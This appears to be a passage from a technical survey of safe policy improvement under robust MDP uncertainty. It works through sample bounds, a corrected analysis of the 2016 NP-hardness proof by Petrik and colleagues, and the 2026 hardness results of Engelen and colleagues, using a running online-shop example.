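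| γ | Largest possible loss | Factor | Errors must add up to less than | Samples per pair to reach this | Samples per pair to limit the loss to 5% of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 180 | 0.111 | 8,800 | 3.5 million |
| 0.95 | 40 | 760 | 0.053 | 39,000 | 16 million |
| 0.99 | 200 | 19,800 | 0.010 | 1.1 million | 430 million |

The shop's dozen or so phone calls give an error of about 1.5. If the optimal policy spends more than about 7% of its discounted time in states where it phones customers, that alone pushes the errors above 0.11 at γ = 0.9. The shop can't check whether this is so, because it doesn't know the optimal policy.

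Sample requirements this large are common. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reports that safe policy improvement often requires too many samples for practical use, so users treat the minimum number of samples as a setting to tune. The paper's method breaks each transition into a series of two-way branches, so the number of samples required per state-action pair grows with the logarithm of the number of states, instead of roughly in proportion to it.

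Part of the problem is that the bound overcounts errors when a policy encounters uncertain transitions week after week. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that the usual proof of how far a policy's return can shift between two models adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. They instead track how much probability the two models still have in common, which gives the best possible bound for a given uniform error. With their bound, an error of 0.11 for each policy is small enough at γ = 0.9, whereas the earlier bound required the two errors to total less than 0.11. This reduces the number of samples needed per pair from about 8,800 to 2,200.

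However, the original bound can be exact when the uncertainty affects only one step. Petrik and colleagues give an example, shown here with numbers. Two actions each lead to either a permanent good state worth 10 or a permanent bad state worth −10, with γ = 0.9. The baseline's action reaches the good state with a probability between 0.50 and 0.55 (the true value is 0.50), and the other action reaches it with a probability between 0.55 and 0.60 (the true value is 0.60).

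In the worst case both probabilities are 0.55, so switching guarantees no improvement and keeping the baseline is a solution. The true returns are 0 and 1.8, so keeping the baseline loses 1.8. The error is 0.05 for each action, and the first step has a weight of 10%, so each average error is 0.005 and the bound is 180 × 0.01 = 1.8. Switching is also a solution, with no loss. But if the second action were slightly worse, keeping the baseline would be the only solution, and its loss would be just under the bound.

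### Comparison with simpler methods

The simplest alternative is to treat the estimate P̂ as the truth and use the policy that is optimal for it. Its loss, as Petrik and colleagues show in their Theorem 8, is at most

2γR_max/(1 − γ)² · (largest error of any state-action pair).

The paper describes this guarantee as weaker because a single badly known action anywhere makes the bound large, even if no good policy would use that action. The guarantee is often weaker, but not when every pair has the same error e. In that case, this bound contains e once, whereas the bound for π_S contains it twice, once for π* and once for the baseline. The simpler method's bound is then half as large, although the method still isn't safe. Its bound is smaller because its proof compares P* directly with P̂, which is at most e away, while the other proof must allow for models up to 2e away.

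Theorem 12 in the same paper gives the accept-or-reject algorithm the same loss bound as π_S, and Theorem 14 does the same for the reward-adjusted method. The bound therefore can't show that comparing policies under the same model is any better. It can't because the last step of the proof uses a separate model for each policy. In the ±10 example, the baseline's loss and the optimal policy's guaranteed improvement are both 1, so before that step the proof limits the loss of π_S to 1 − 1 = 0. That step raises the limit to 1 + 9 + 10 = 20.

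In the ±10 example, π_S loses nothing and the accept-or-reject algorithm loses 1. In the new country, that algorithm rejects the discount, which earns 2 in the worst case, because the baseline might also earn 2. It keeps the baseline and loses 1 in either model, whereas the even mixture loses 1/2. The first inequality in the chain shows that the loss of π_S is smaller than the baseline's by at least the guaranteed improvement of π_S.

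## The 2016 proof that the problem is NP-hard

A shop can benefit from π_S only if it can compute π_S. Theorem 6 of Petrik and colleagues states that this problem is NP-hard. It states the same of policy comparison, in which the shop has already chosen π and only nature still has a choice to make:

minimize over ξ in Ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ].

The proof first handles policy comparison by turning a logical formula into a decision problem in which this minimum is −2 if the formula is satisfiable and −1 if it isn't. It then adds back the choice of π. The example is again the formula (a or b or not c) and (not a or d or b).

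### Nature as the decision maker

Once the shop has fixed its policy, only nature has decisions to make. Nature's problem is then an ordinary MDP, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP. A model ξ is a decision rule for nature that specifies where the shop's action leads in each state.

For a single policy, updating one number per state is enough to find nature's best rule, as in the standard robust problem. This works even if one choice by nature sets the transitions of several actions in a state, as long as that choice doesn't restrict nature's choices in other states.

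With two policies, nature acts in two MDPs with the same states. Its objective is a low return in the process that π generates and a high return in the process that π_B generates, but it must use the same rule in both. A choice that helps nature in one process may hurt it in the other, so one number per state is no longer enough to determine nature's best choice.

A NIPS 2016 reviewer of the paper by Petrik and colleagues thought that finding one rule for two MDPs might be of independent interest, and asked whether the proof covered the general problem. It does, because reversing the sign of the rewards in the second MDP turns the difference between the two returns into a sum. The proof therefore shows that minimizing the total return of two MDPs with a single rule is NP-hard.

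### A process that scans and a process that audits

The example formula has four variables and six literals. A literal is a variable or its negation at one particular place in the formula, so the two appearances of b count as two literals. Petrik and colleagues create one state for each variable and two states for each literal.

In a variable's state, nature chooses between true and false. Each literal has two states, its T-copy and its F-copy, and in each of them nature chooses between 1 and 0. Nature marks the literal's variable as true by choosing 1 at the T-copy, and as false by choosing 1 at the F-copy. These marks can contradict each other or nature's choice in the variable's own state. Nature makes 16 two-way choices in all, so it has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, deterministic rules.

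Under the policy π, the process scans the clauses, starting at the first literal of the first clause and moving according to nature's choices at the copies. A plain literal such as b counts as true if nature chose 1 at its T-copy and 0 at its F-copy. A negated literal such as "not c" counts as true if nature chose 0 at its T-copy and 1 at its F-copy. After a true literal the process goes to the next clause, and after a false one it goes to the next literal in the same clause. The process ends with a reward of 0 if some clause has no true literal, and with a reward of −1, the outcome for π that favors nature, if every clause has one.

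The baseline generates a process that checks the variables one at a time, starting in the state for a. If nature chooses "true" there, the process visits the T-copy of every literal that contains a, and if nature chooses "false", it visits the F-copies. At each copy, the process continues if nature has chosen 1 and ends with a reward of 0 if nature has chosen 0. After a, it checks the other variables in the same way. If they all pass, it ends with a reward of +1, which is the outcome nature tries to get from the baseline. Neither process has any other rewards, and the discount factor is 1.

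Each literal needs two copies because transitions in an MDP depend only on the current state. If a literal had just one state, the audit would arrive there with no record of whether nature had called the variable true or false. With two copies, the state itself holds that record. The two processes treat the four possible pairs of choices as follows:

| Choice at T-copy | Choice at F-copy | Value of the variable that passes the audit | Kind of literal that the scan counts as true |
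|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | True | Plain |
| 0 | 1 | False | Negated |
| 1 | 1 | Either | None |
| 0 | 0 | None | None |

Nature could make the audit very easy by choosing 1 everywhere, but then the scan would count every literal as false.

The paper's drawing of the audit shows only the variables a and b, and a NIPS reviewer asked why states such as the copies of "not c" were missing. Leaving them out is harmless here because c and d each appear only once, so nature can always give each a value that matches its only literal. The audit matters for a and b because each appears in both clauses, so nature might treat it as true in one and false in the other.

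### Why a difference of −2 means that the formula is satisfiable

Making b true is enough to satisfy the example formula. Suppose nature also makes a and c true and d false, and sets all the copies to match.

| Literal | Choice at T-copy | Choice at F-copy | What the scan does |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (clause 1) | 1 | 0 | Counts it as true and goes to clause 2 |
| b (clause 1) | 1 | 0 | Skips it |
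| not c (clause 1) | 1 | 0 | Skips it |
| not a (clause 2) | 1 | 0 | Counts it as false |
| d (clause 2) | 0 | 1 | Counts it as false |
| b (clause 2) | 1 | 0 | Counts it as true and ends with −1 |

The audit starts at a, where nature chose "true", and finds a 1 at the T-copies of "a" and "not a". It then finds a 1 at both T-copies for b, the T-copy for c and the F-copy for d, and ends with +1. The difference between the two returns is −1 − 1 = −2. The same construction works for any satisfying assignment of any formula.

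Nature can't reach −2 by choosing values that contradict its own truth assignment. Suppose it sets a to true and b and d to false, which makes the second clause false. It can still get the scan through that clause by choosing 1 and 0 at the copies of the clause's last literal, b. But because b is set to false, the audit visits the F-copy of that literal, where the value is 0, and ends with a reward of 0. The difference is then only −1.

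Whenever a deterministic rule gives a difference of −2, the scan must have ended with −1 and the audit with +1. The truth values that nature chose in the variables' states form an assignment. Because the scan succeeded, every clause contains a literal that was counted as true in the scan. If this literal is plain, its F-copy has a 0. The audit would have failed there if nature had chosen false for the variable, so nature chose true, and the literal is true. If the literal is negated, its T-copy has a 0, so nature must have chosen false, and the literal is again true. Every clause therefore has a true literal, so the assignment satisfies the formula.

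If the formula is unsatisfiable, the lowest difference a deterministic rule can reach is −1. Nature can always reach −1 by passing just one of the two tests. For instance, it can set every variable to true and choose 1 at every T-copy, which passes the audit.

Nature may also choose probabilities between 0 and 1, but this doesn't help it. Each process visits any given state at most once, so if nature changes its probability in one state and keeps all its other choices, each return changes linearly, and so does the difference between them. One of the two pure choices in that state is therefore at least as good for nature as any mixture, and nature can replace its mixtures with pure choices one state at a time without raising the difference. Petrik and colleagues suggest ruling out mixtures by introducing a discount factor, but linearity makes this unnecessary. Engelen and colleagues use a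 similar argument in their proof.

The printed proof has some wrong signs in this part. It gives π a return of 1 and the baseline a return of −1 under a satisfying assignment, which would make the difference +2. The drawings of the two processes and the stated minimum of −2 require the opposite signs.

Asking whether the difference can reach −2 is therefore equivalent to asking whether the formula is satisfiable. A shop would more naturally ask whether π is certain never to fall 2 behind the baseline. The answer is yes exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, which is why Engelen and colleagues describe policy comparison as coNP-hard. An algorithm that computed the minimum would answer both questions.

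### Adding the choice of policy

Finding the best policy isn't necessarily hard just because comparing policies is. In the construction so far, π always does worse than the baseline in the worst case, by 1 or by 2. A shop free to choose its policy could keep the baseline and get a difference of 0, without learning anything about the formula. The second half of the proof therefore makes the baseline so expensive that the shop has to switch to the scan.

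Petrik and colleagues combine the two processes into one robust MDP with two actions in every state. The scan action has the same transitions as the scanning process, while the audit action has those of the auditing process and subtracts 3 from the reward. The rewards at the end stay the same. The baseline always takes the audit action.

The two original processes start in different states, so the combined process needs a common starting state. It can start in the state for a, where the audit action leads to nature's choice of a truth value and the scan action leads to the first literal of the first clause. In the other variables' states, which the scan never visits, the scan action can end the process with a reward of 0.

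A policy that always scans earns at least −1 in every model. Now compare it with a policy that takes the audit action somewhere. From the moment it does so, this policy has paid at least 3 and can gain at most 1 at the end, so it earns at most −2 from then on. Until that moment it has behaved exactly like the scan. Always scanning is therefore at least as good as any other policy in every model, including policies that randomize, so it has the largest guaranteed improvement. (The paper puts the other policies' returns at −3 or less, which overlooks the possible +1. The conclusion is the same.)

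The baseline pays 3 at every step. Let k be the number of variables plus the number of literals, which is 4 + 6 = 10 in the example. A complete audit visits each variable once and one copy of each literal, so it takes k steps and costs 30. If a failed audit costs 30 as well, the possible outcomes are:

| Scan | Audit | Return of scanning | Return of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
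| Passes | Passes | −1 | −29 | 28 |
| Passes | Fails | −1 | −30 | 29 |
| Fails | Passes | 0 | −29 | 29 |
| Fails | Fails | 0 | −30 | 30 |

Nature minimizes the difference. It can reach 28 (3k − 2) only by passing both tests, and it can pass both only if the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise the best guaranteed improvement is 29. An algorithm that computed the best guaranteed improvement would therefore decide SAT.

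The printed version has the wrong signs here too, placing the baseline's return between 3k and 3k + 1 instead of between −3k and −3k + 1.

A more serious error is that the printed proof assumes every audit has the same length, whereas in the paper's drawing a failed audit ends immediately. Nature can therefore make the audit fail at the very first literal, after two steps, so that the baseline loses only 6 instead of 30. Nature can still get the scan through every clause, and the difference is then −1 + 6 = 5. This works for any formula with at least two literals, so the best guaranteed improvement would always be 5, whatever the formula.

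The repair is to send a failed audit through a chain of extra states, each costing 3, until it has taken k steps. This adds fewer than k states, so the translation still takes polynomial time. Engelen and colleagues also extend the shorter paths in their construction to a common length, but they do so to give every final reward the same discount. This also shows how to handle a discount factor below 1, because if every path takes H steps, multiplying the final rewards by 1/γᴴ cancels the discounting. The penalty for the audit action then has to grow as well.

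### Where the proof needs coupled uncertainty

Petrik and colleagues state their theorem for independent uncertainty. Their proof, however, uses a different kind. This is visible in any single state, such as the T-copy of the first literal, a:

| Nature's choice | Next state after the scan action | Next state after the audit action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F-copy of the same literal | T-copy of "not a" in clause 2 |
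| 0 | T-copy of b in clause 1 | Start of the chain for failed audits |

The proof allows nature to choose one row of this table, or a mixture of the two rows, and that choice fixes the transitions of both actions. Under independent uncertainty, nature could also combine the first entry of one row with the second entry of the other, such as 0 for the scan action and 1 for the audit action in the same state.

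This freedom destroys the reduction. The new policy always takes the scan action and the baseline always takes the audit action, so they never use the same state-action pair. Under independent uncertainty the minimum therefore splits into two parts, as it did for the shop that replaced every email with a phone call:

min over ξ of ρ(π, ξ) − max over ξ of ρ(π_B, ξ) = −1 − 1 = −2.

Nature can pass the scan for any formula by making the first literal of every clause count as true, and it can pass the audit by choosing "true" and 1 throughout. The minimum is therefore −2 whether or not the formula is satisfiable, and the best guaranteed improvement in the combined problem is always 3k − 2.

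The shortest unsatisfiable formula, "a and not a", is small enough to check by hand. It has two clauses with one literal each. To pass the scan, nature must make these choices:

| Literal | Choice at T-copy | Choice at F-copy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| not a | 0 | 1 |

The audit needs a 1 at both T-copies if nature calls variable a true, and at both F-copies if nature calls it false. But the second T-copy and the first F-copy each have a 0, so under coupled uncertainty nature can't pass both tests, and the minimum is −1, as it should be for an unsatisfiable formula. Under independent uncertainty, nature can call a true and, at the second T-copy, choose 0 for the scan action and 1 for the audit action. Both tests then pass, and the minimum is −2 even though the formula is unsatisfiable. With k = 3, the combined problem gives 8 in the coupled case and 7 in the independent case.

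Letting both policies take the same action would not solve the problem, because they would then move to the same next state, and the proof requires the scan and the audit to go to different states after the same choice by nature. A construction for independent uncertainty has to let the policies share the uncertain transition and then separate them, as Engelen and colleagues do in their own hardness proof.

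Engelen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, also say that the result stated in the 2016 paper was "proved only under a restrictive constraint imposed on the policies". They don't specify the constraint. They may mean the coupling described here, which requires nature to follow the same decision rule in both processes, but their wording could also refer to the shop's policies. Either way, their other results support the diagnosis. They show that policy comparison takes polynomial time under independent uncertainty if the two policies share no uncertain choice, and the policies in the 2016 construction share none.

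The 2016 construction doesn't prove the theorem's claim about independent uncertainty, though the claim could still be true. With its signs and path lengths corrected, the construction proves that both problems are NP-hard under coupled uncertainty. It needs coupling only between actions in the same state, which is called s-rectangular uncertainty.

That is still a substantial result, because the worst-case return of a single policy is usually easy to compute under this kind of coupling. In the construction, always scanning has a worst-case return of −1 for every formula, so computing it is trivial. The difficulty comes from subtracting the baseline's return under the same model.

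The online shop's problem has the kind of coupling that the 2016 proof uses if the shop believes that each customer responds either to price or to attention. The proof doesn't apply if the shop builds its uncertainty set from separate counts for each action.

### How the input describes the models

A NIPS 2016 reviewer of the paper by Petrik and colleagues separately objected that the theorem "isn't correct as-is" because hardness depends on how the input describes the uncertainty set. If the input lists every model, an algorithm can evaluate both policies in each one and keep the smallest difference. This takes time roughly proportional to the length of the list, so comparing the policies is easy.

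A reduction that had to list every deterministic model would not run in polynomial time, because the list is too long. The example formula already gives 65,536 models. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three literals gives nature 2,500 two-way choices, and therefore about 10⁷⁵² models. The proof avoids this by listing the two options in each state, which describes the same models in only a few thousand lines for the larger formula.

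The reviewer was right that the theorem should specify how Ξ is described. The published paper does so indirectly, by defining Ξ through the estimate P̂ and the error function e(s,a). For the shop, 40 estimated distributions and 40 error bounds are enough to describe infinitely many models.

Petrik and colleagues describe nature's two options in a state as the extreme points of an L1 set, but this doesn't quite fit the construction, even apart from the coupling. With the estimate split evenly between the two next states, an L1 set needs an error bound of at least 1 to contain both options. But a bound of 1 also lets nature move half of the probability to any third state, such as the one where the audit ends with +1. The construction therefore needs a rule that transitions with an estimated probability of zero are impossible.

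A shop may have only a short list of candidate models, for example one from each of several consultants. Computing a given policy's guaranteed improvement is then easy, no matter how the models couple their transitions. With the two models of how customers respond to personal contact, the computation takes two evaluations of the new policy and two of the baseline.

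## Hardness when each transition is uncertain independently

A shop that builds its uncertainty set from separate counts for each action has independent uncertainty, which the 2016 construction doesn't cover. In August 2026, Engelen and colleagues showed that computing the worst-case difference between two given policies is coNP-hard under independent uncertainty (Theorem 14). This holds even if both policies are deterministic, the process never returns to a state it has left, and every uncertain transition has only two possible outcomes.

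### A transition that both policies share

In the 2016 construction, the two policies take different actions in the same state, and nature's choice for one action has to determine the transition of the other. Engelen and colleagues instead use states with only one action, which both policies have to take. This action leads to one of two outcome states, labeled 0 and 1, and nature chooses the probability of each. In the outcome state, the two policies take different actions, whose next states are certain.

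Nature therefore makes a single binary choice that affects both policies. Independence gives it no extra freedom, because only one state-action pair is uncertain. The online shop has a transition of this kind if both of its policies send the same email and differ only in what they do after the customer replies or doesn't.

As in the 2016 construction, an L1 set can describe this choice only if e(s,a) is at least 1 and a separate rule excludes every other next state.

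### From a formula to two policies

Engelen and colleagues illustrate the reduction with the formula

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃).

It has three variables and six literals. Each variable has one bit for its value, 1 for true and 0 for false. Each literal has two more bits, a true-bit and a false-bit, which correspond to nature's choices at the T-copy and F-copy in the 2016 construction. Nature sets all 15 bits independently, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, deterministic models.

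The clause policy scans the clauses by the same rules as in 2016. A plain literal counts as true if its bits are 1 and 0, and a negated literal counts as true if they are 0 and 1. The policy earns 1 if every clause has a true literal, and 0 otherwise.

The consistency policy starts with a random step that selects one of the n variables, each with probability 1/n. It then reads the variable's value. If the value is 1, it checks that the true-bit is 1 at every literal that contains the variable. If the value is 0, it checks the false-bits instead. It earns −1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected return is minus the share of variables that would pass.

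Let the clause policy be the baseline and the consistency policy the new policy. The robust baseline regret is the largest possible value of the clause policy's return minus the consistency policy's return. In any deterministic model, this difference is the share of variables that pass their checks, plus 1 if the clause policy passes.

Making x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ false satisfies the formula. Nature can then set the bits as follows:

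| Clause | Literal | True-bit | False-bit | Counted as true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | not x₂ | 1 | 0 | No |
| 1 | x₃ | 0 | 1 | No |
| 2 | not x₁ | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | x₂ | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | x₃ | 0 | 1 | No |

Each clause has a true literal, so the clause policy passes. Both literals that contain x₁ have a true-bit of 1, as do both that contain x₂. Both literals that contain x₃ have a false-bit of 1. So all three variables pass, and the difference is 1 + 1 = 2.

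Now suppose nature makes x₂ true and the other two variables false, which makes the first clause false. If it sets all the other bits to match, every variable passes but the clause policy fails, so the difference is 1. Nature can do better by setting the true-bit of the first literal, x₁, to 1 and its false-bit to 0. The clause policy then passes, but the check of x₁ fails because the variable's value and this literal's false-bit are both 0. The other two variables still pass, so the difference is 1 + 2/3 = 5/3.

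Changing x₁ to true wouldn't make the check pass, because the literal "not x₁" in the second clause has a true-bit of 0.

### The gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas

As in the 2016 proof, the clause policy and all n variables can pass together only if the variables' values satisfy the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, at least one of them must fail. The difference is at most 1 if the clause policy fails, and at most 1 + (n − 1)/n if it passes, because at least one variable then fails. So the regret is exactly 2 for a satisfiable formula and at most 2 − 1/n for an unsatisfiable one.

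Engelen and colleagues place the threshold halfway, at 2 − 1/(2n), which is 11/6 for three variables. The regret is at or below this threshold exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, which makes policy comparison coNP-hard.

This construction correctly handles the formula "a and not a", for which the 2016 construction gives the wrong answer under independent uncertainty. Passing the scan fixes the bits of both literals, and the variable then fails its check whichever value it has. The regret is 1, which equals 2 − 1/n with n = 1.

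The random choice of a variable isn't essential. If the consistency policy checked all the variables in turn, as the audit in the 2016 construction does, a single failure would reduce its return to 0. The regret would then be 2 for a satisfiable formula and at most 1 for an unsatisfiable one.

### Paths of equal length

With discounting, the same final reward would be worth more after a short scan than after a long one. Engelen and colleagues avoid this by extending every path to H steps and multiplying the final rewards by 1/γᴴ.

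The reduction uses γ = 361/400, or 0.9025. In the example, the longest scan takes 31 steps, so the final reward is about 24. With 400 clauses of three literals, the longest scan takes 6,001 steps and the final reward has 268 digits. The reduction still runs in polynomial time because the number of digits grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

No shop has rewards like that, but the comparison doesn't depend on this value of γ. With γ = 1 − 1/H, the final reward would be about 2.7 for a formula of any length. For the 400 clauses, γ would be about 0.9998.

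### Why nature needs only extreme points

Nature may also choose a probability p between 0 and 1 for each bit, but this doesn't help it. As in the 2016 construction, neither policy can use the same uncertain transition twice in one run, so the difference between their returns is linear in each p and is largest at p = 0 or p = 1.

Engelen and colleagues extend this argument to any independent uncertainty set described by linear inequalities. They also allow some cycles. A policy may repeatedly use an uncertain transition if the other policy doesn't use it. Its return is then a ratio of two linear functions of p, which either never falls or never rises as p increases. The other policy's return doesn't change, so the difference is again largest at an extreme point. The argument requires only that no uncertain choice shared by both policies lies on a cycle of either policy.

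Under this condition, a "no" answer has a short proof. If the regret exceeds the threshold, it does so in some extreme model whose probabilities are fractions of polynomial length. Solving linear equations gives both policies' returns in that model. Policy comparison is therefore in coNP, and since it is also coNP-hard, it is coNP-complete.

### A shared choice on a cycle

A small example from Engelen and colleagues, restated here for the shop, shows what goes wrong without the condition. Suppose the shop sends offers to a customer, who ignores each one with the same unknown probability x. A customer who accepts is worth 2 one period later, and the discount factor is 1/2. Under the baseline, the shop waits one period after an ignored offer and then tries again, while under the new policy it gives up after one offer.

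The new policy earns ½ · (1 − x) · 2 = 1 − x. The baseline's return V satisfies

V = ½ · [ x · ½V + (1 − x) · 2 ],

which gives V = (1 − x)/(1 − x/4). The difference is

V − (1 − x) = x(1 − x)/(4 − x).

| x | Baseline | New policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.308 | 0.250 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trying again makes a difference only when x is between 0 and 1, because every customer accepts the first offer at x = 0 and nobody accepts any offer at x = 1. Setting the derivative of the difference to zero gives x² − 8x + 4 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.536. The difference there is 7 − 4√3, or about 0.072, which is 13% of what the baseline earns.

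The new policy matches the baseline at the extreme points but is worse in every other model, so a shop that checked only the extreme points would wrongly conclude that the new policy was safe. The worst model lies in the interior of the uncertainty set, at an irrational probability.

A nearby fraction is often enough to answer a yes-or-no question. For example, x = 1/2 gives a regret of 1/14, which proves that the regret exceeds 0.07. But the closer the threshold lies to 7 − 4√3, the more digits of x the proof needs. In larger problems with many such cycles, nobody has shown that a polynomial number of digits is always enough.

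### Comparing sums of square roots

Engelen and colleagues use this effect to prove a different kind of hardness. For any whole number b of at least 2, they build a loop in which both policies pass through the same uncertain transition, which sends them back to the start with probability p. One policy takes a step longer to go round the loop than the other. If the loops were equally long, the difference between the returns would be largest at p = 0 or p = 1. With unequal loops and suitable rewards, the largest difference is exactly C − √b, where, with m as √b rounded up,

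C = m/(2γ) + γb/(2m).

For b = 2 and γ = 0.9025, this is 1.559 − 1.414 = 0.145.

The process begins with a random step into one of several loops, each with its own b and unknown p, so that the regret includes a square root from each loop. After the rewards are scaled to cancel the probabilities of the random step, the regret is the sum of the C's minus the sum of the square roots. Deciding whether the regret is at most ΣC − k is therefore the same as deciding whether the square roots add up to at least k.

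The sum of square roots can be extremely close to k. For example, √9,999 + √10,001 is about 199.99999975, so a calculation to six decimal places can't distinguish it from 200. Elder (2026), in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*, says that whether the sum can be compared with k in polynomial time is a longstanding open problem. Equality is easy to check, because square roots of whole numbers add up to a whole number only if each of them is whole. But no one has proved that an unequal sum must differ from k by more than some known amount that a computer can resolve with polynomially many digits. Elder shows that such a bound would solve the problem in polynomial time.

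An error in the ninth decimal place makes no practical difference to a shop, so this hardness is mainly of theoretical interest. Rounding doesn't remove the hardness that comes from logical formulas, because the two possible answers in that case differ by at least 1/n, which is 1/3 in the example.

### General coupling

If the uncertainty set can make any transitions depend on each other, policy comparison is complete for ∀ℝ, the complexity class of the universal theory of the reals. A typical question in this class is whether a polynomial is at most zero for all values of its variables within some range. The class contains coNP, and its counterpart ∃ℝ, which covers questions about whether a solution exists, contains NP.

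The reduction builds a policy whose return equals the polynomial. For p − p², a random step leads to one of two branches. The first has one uncertain transition, which continues with probability p and otherwise ends the process. The second has two in a row, so the process continues through both with probability p². With suitable final rewards, the branches contribute p and −p² to the return. Comparing this policy with one that always earns 0 then shows whether the polynomial stays at or below zero. This one doesn't, since the difference in return reaches 1/4 at p = 1/2.

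The proof needs coupling because the three transitions must all have the same p. If they were uncertain independently, nature could set p to 1 for the first and 0 for the other two, and the difference would be 1.

One of the two policies always earns 0 in this construction, so finding the other policy's best-case return is already hard. Under independent uncertainty, Suilen and Pérez can evaluate any single policy in polynomial time, and the problem becomes hard only when both policies must be compared on the same model.

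Engelen and colleagues note that all these problems can be solved with polynomial memory, though possibly in exponential time. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) has since tightened this limit by placing ∃ℝ in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes based on counting the solutions to problems like SAT. The hierarchy contains the complement of every problem in it, so it also includes ∀ℝ and therefore policy comparison.

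### Choosing a policy by regret against the best policy

Engelen and colleagues also prove hardness results for regret against the best policy, where the comparison policy changes with the model. They make one fixed policy the best in every model by adding a "bonus" action to each state, which has the same effect as that policy's usual action but pays a large extra reward. The regret of any policy without access to the bonus is then a known constant plus its worst-case difference from the fixed policy. In their worked example, the constant is 400/13, or about 30.8, and the worst-case difference is about 0.4. Computing a given policy's regret is therefore at least as hard as comparing two policies.

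If the shop may choose its policy, it would otherwise take the bonus too. To prevent this, the proof lets nature divert anyone who takes the bonus into a ruinous state. The best policy for a given model takes the bonus wherever nature does not divert the taker and avoids it elsewhere. The shop has to choose before nature does, so taking the bonus is too risky. This restricts the shop to the policies required for the proof, up to an error that can be made as small as necessary, and choosing the policy with the least regret is coNP-hard.

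A separate construction shows that the same problem is NP-hard. The fixed policy now checks for a clause in which every literal is false, while the new policy chooses a value for each variable and checks it against nature's bits. Making x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ false satisfies the example formula, so if the new policy chooses these values, nature can't let both policies pass, and the difference is at most 1. If it makes only x₂ true, the first clause is false, and the difference can reach 2.

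If the formula is unsatisfiable, the difference is at least 1 + 2⁻ⁿ even when the new policy randomizes. The policy's more likely value for each variable has probability at least 1/2, so the policy chooses the assignment made up of these values with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, and nature can set the bits to match that assignment. The gap of 2⁻ⁿ is tiny for large n, but writing it down takes only about n binary digits.

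If the shop may use only deterministic policies and the process has no cycles, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains both NP and coNP, and its problems involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response.

Engelen and colleagues developed these results to study portfolios, which are small sets of policies prepared in advance. The operator chooses among them as evidence about the true model comes in. For the actuator with the unknown slip, choosing among the settings 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces the largest shortfall from 1/4 to 1/16.

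Checking a portfolio is ∀ℝ-complete even under independent uncertainty, but a simple heuristic does well in simulation. It finds the best policy for each of 100 small regions of the uncertainty set and groups policies that perform similarly. In a simulated data center with returns of up to 2,080, the estimated regret was 14.28 with one policy, 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. These figures are the largest shortfalls in 1,000 sampled models, so the true regret may be higher. They also assume that the operator always identifies the best policy in the portfolio.

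### Choosing a policy against a fixed baseline

The table lists what the two papers prove. "Square-root hard" means at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots. ∃∀ℝ is the class of questions about whether some real numbers satisfy a condition for all values of other real numbers.

| Problem | Independent uncertainty | Coupled uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two given policies | coNP-complete if no shared uncertain choice lies on a cycle; in general coNP-hard and square-root hard | ∀ℝ-complete |
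| Compute a given policy's regret against the best policy | coNP-hard and square-root hard | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Choose one policy by regret against the best policy | NP-hard, coNP-hard and square-root hard | ∀ℝ-hard |
| Choose a portfolio of limited size | At least as hard as choosing one policy | ∃∀ℝ-complete |
| Choose one policy by guaranteed improvement over a fixed baseline | No proof in either paper | NP-hard, by the corrected 2016 construction |

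The last row is the problem the shop wants to solve. Petrik and colleagues state that independence doesn't guarantee an efficient solution, but their proof relies on coupling. Engelen and colleagues' results on choosing a policy don't carry over directly, because the shop can always get zero regret by copying a fixed baseline. In their construction, a fixed baseline would have to take the bonus in every model, including those in which nature diverts it to the ruinous state. A new policy that also took the bonus would do just as badly, so the risk of ruin would no longer be a reason to avoid the bonus.

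Combining the two papers' constructions would probably fill this gap, although neither paper does so. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the consistency policy is the baseline and gets a reward of 1 for passing, while the clause policy gets −1 for passing. The combined construction would keep the states with a single uncertain action and, as Petrik and colleagues do, apply a penalty of 3 to each of the baseline's actions wherever the two policies differ. Extra states with the same penalty can extend the shorter checks until every check has the same total penalty, T.

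Following the clause policy throughout is then at least as good as any other policy in every model, for the same reason as in the 2016 proof. The best guaranteed improvement is T − 2 if the formula is satisfiable and at least T − 2 + 1/n if it isn't. An algorithm that computed this value would therefore decide SAT, even though nature chooses every uncertain transition independently.

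## Cases that can be solved exactly, and what hardness leaves open

Both hardness proofs rely on uncertain transitions that affect both the new policy and the baseline. When few transitions affect both, or when no decision has later consequences, the shop can often find an exact answer quickly. The simplest case is when the shop already knows the baseline's effects.

### A baseline with known transitions

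In Proposition 7, Petrik and colleagues assume that e(s, π_B(s)) = 0 in every state s, so the shop knows the effects of every action the baseline takes, though it may know little about the others. The policy with the highest worst-case return then also has the largest guaranteed improvement, and the shop can find it in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor.

The proof is short. An error bound of zero leaves only one possible distribution, so every model in Ξ agrees with P̂ on all the transitions that the baseline uses. The baseline's return is therefore the same number C in every model, and

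max over π of min over ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ] = max over π of min over ξ of ρ(π, ξ) − C.

Subtracting the constant C doesn't change which policy is best, so the problem reduces to a standard robust MDP. If C is $45 and the highest worst-case return is $47, the best guaranteed improvement is $2, and a deterministic policy achieves it. Randomizing helped in the new country only because the shop didn't know how customers would respond to the baseline's own emails.

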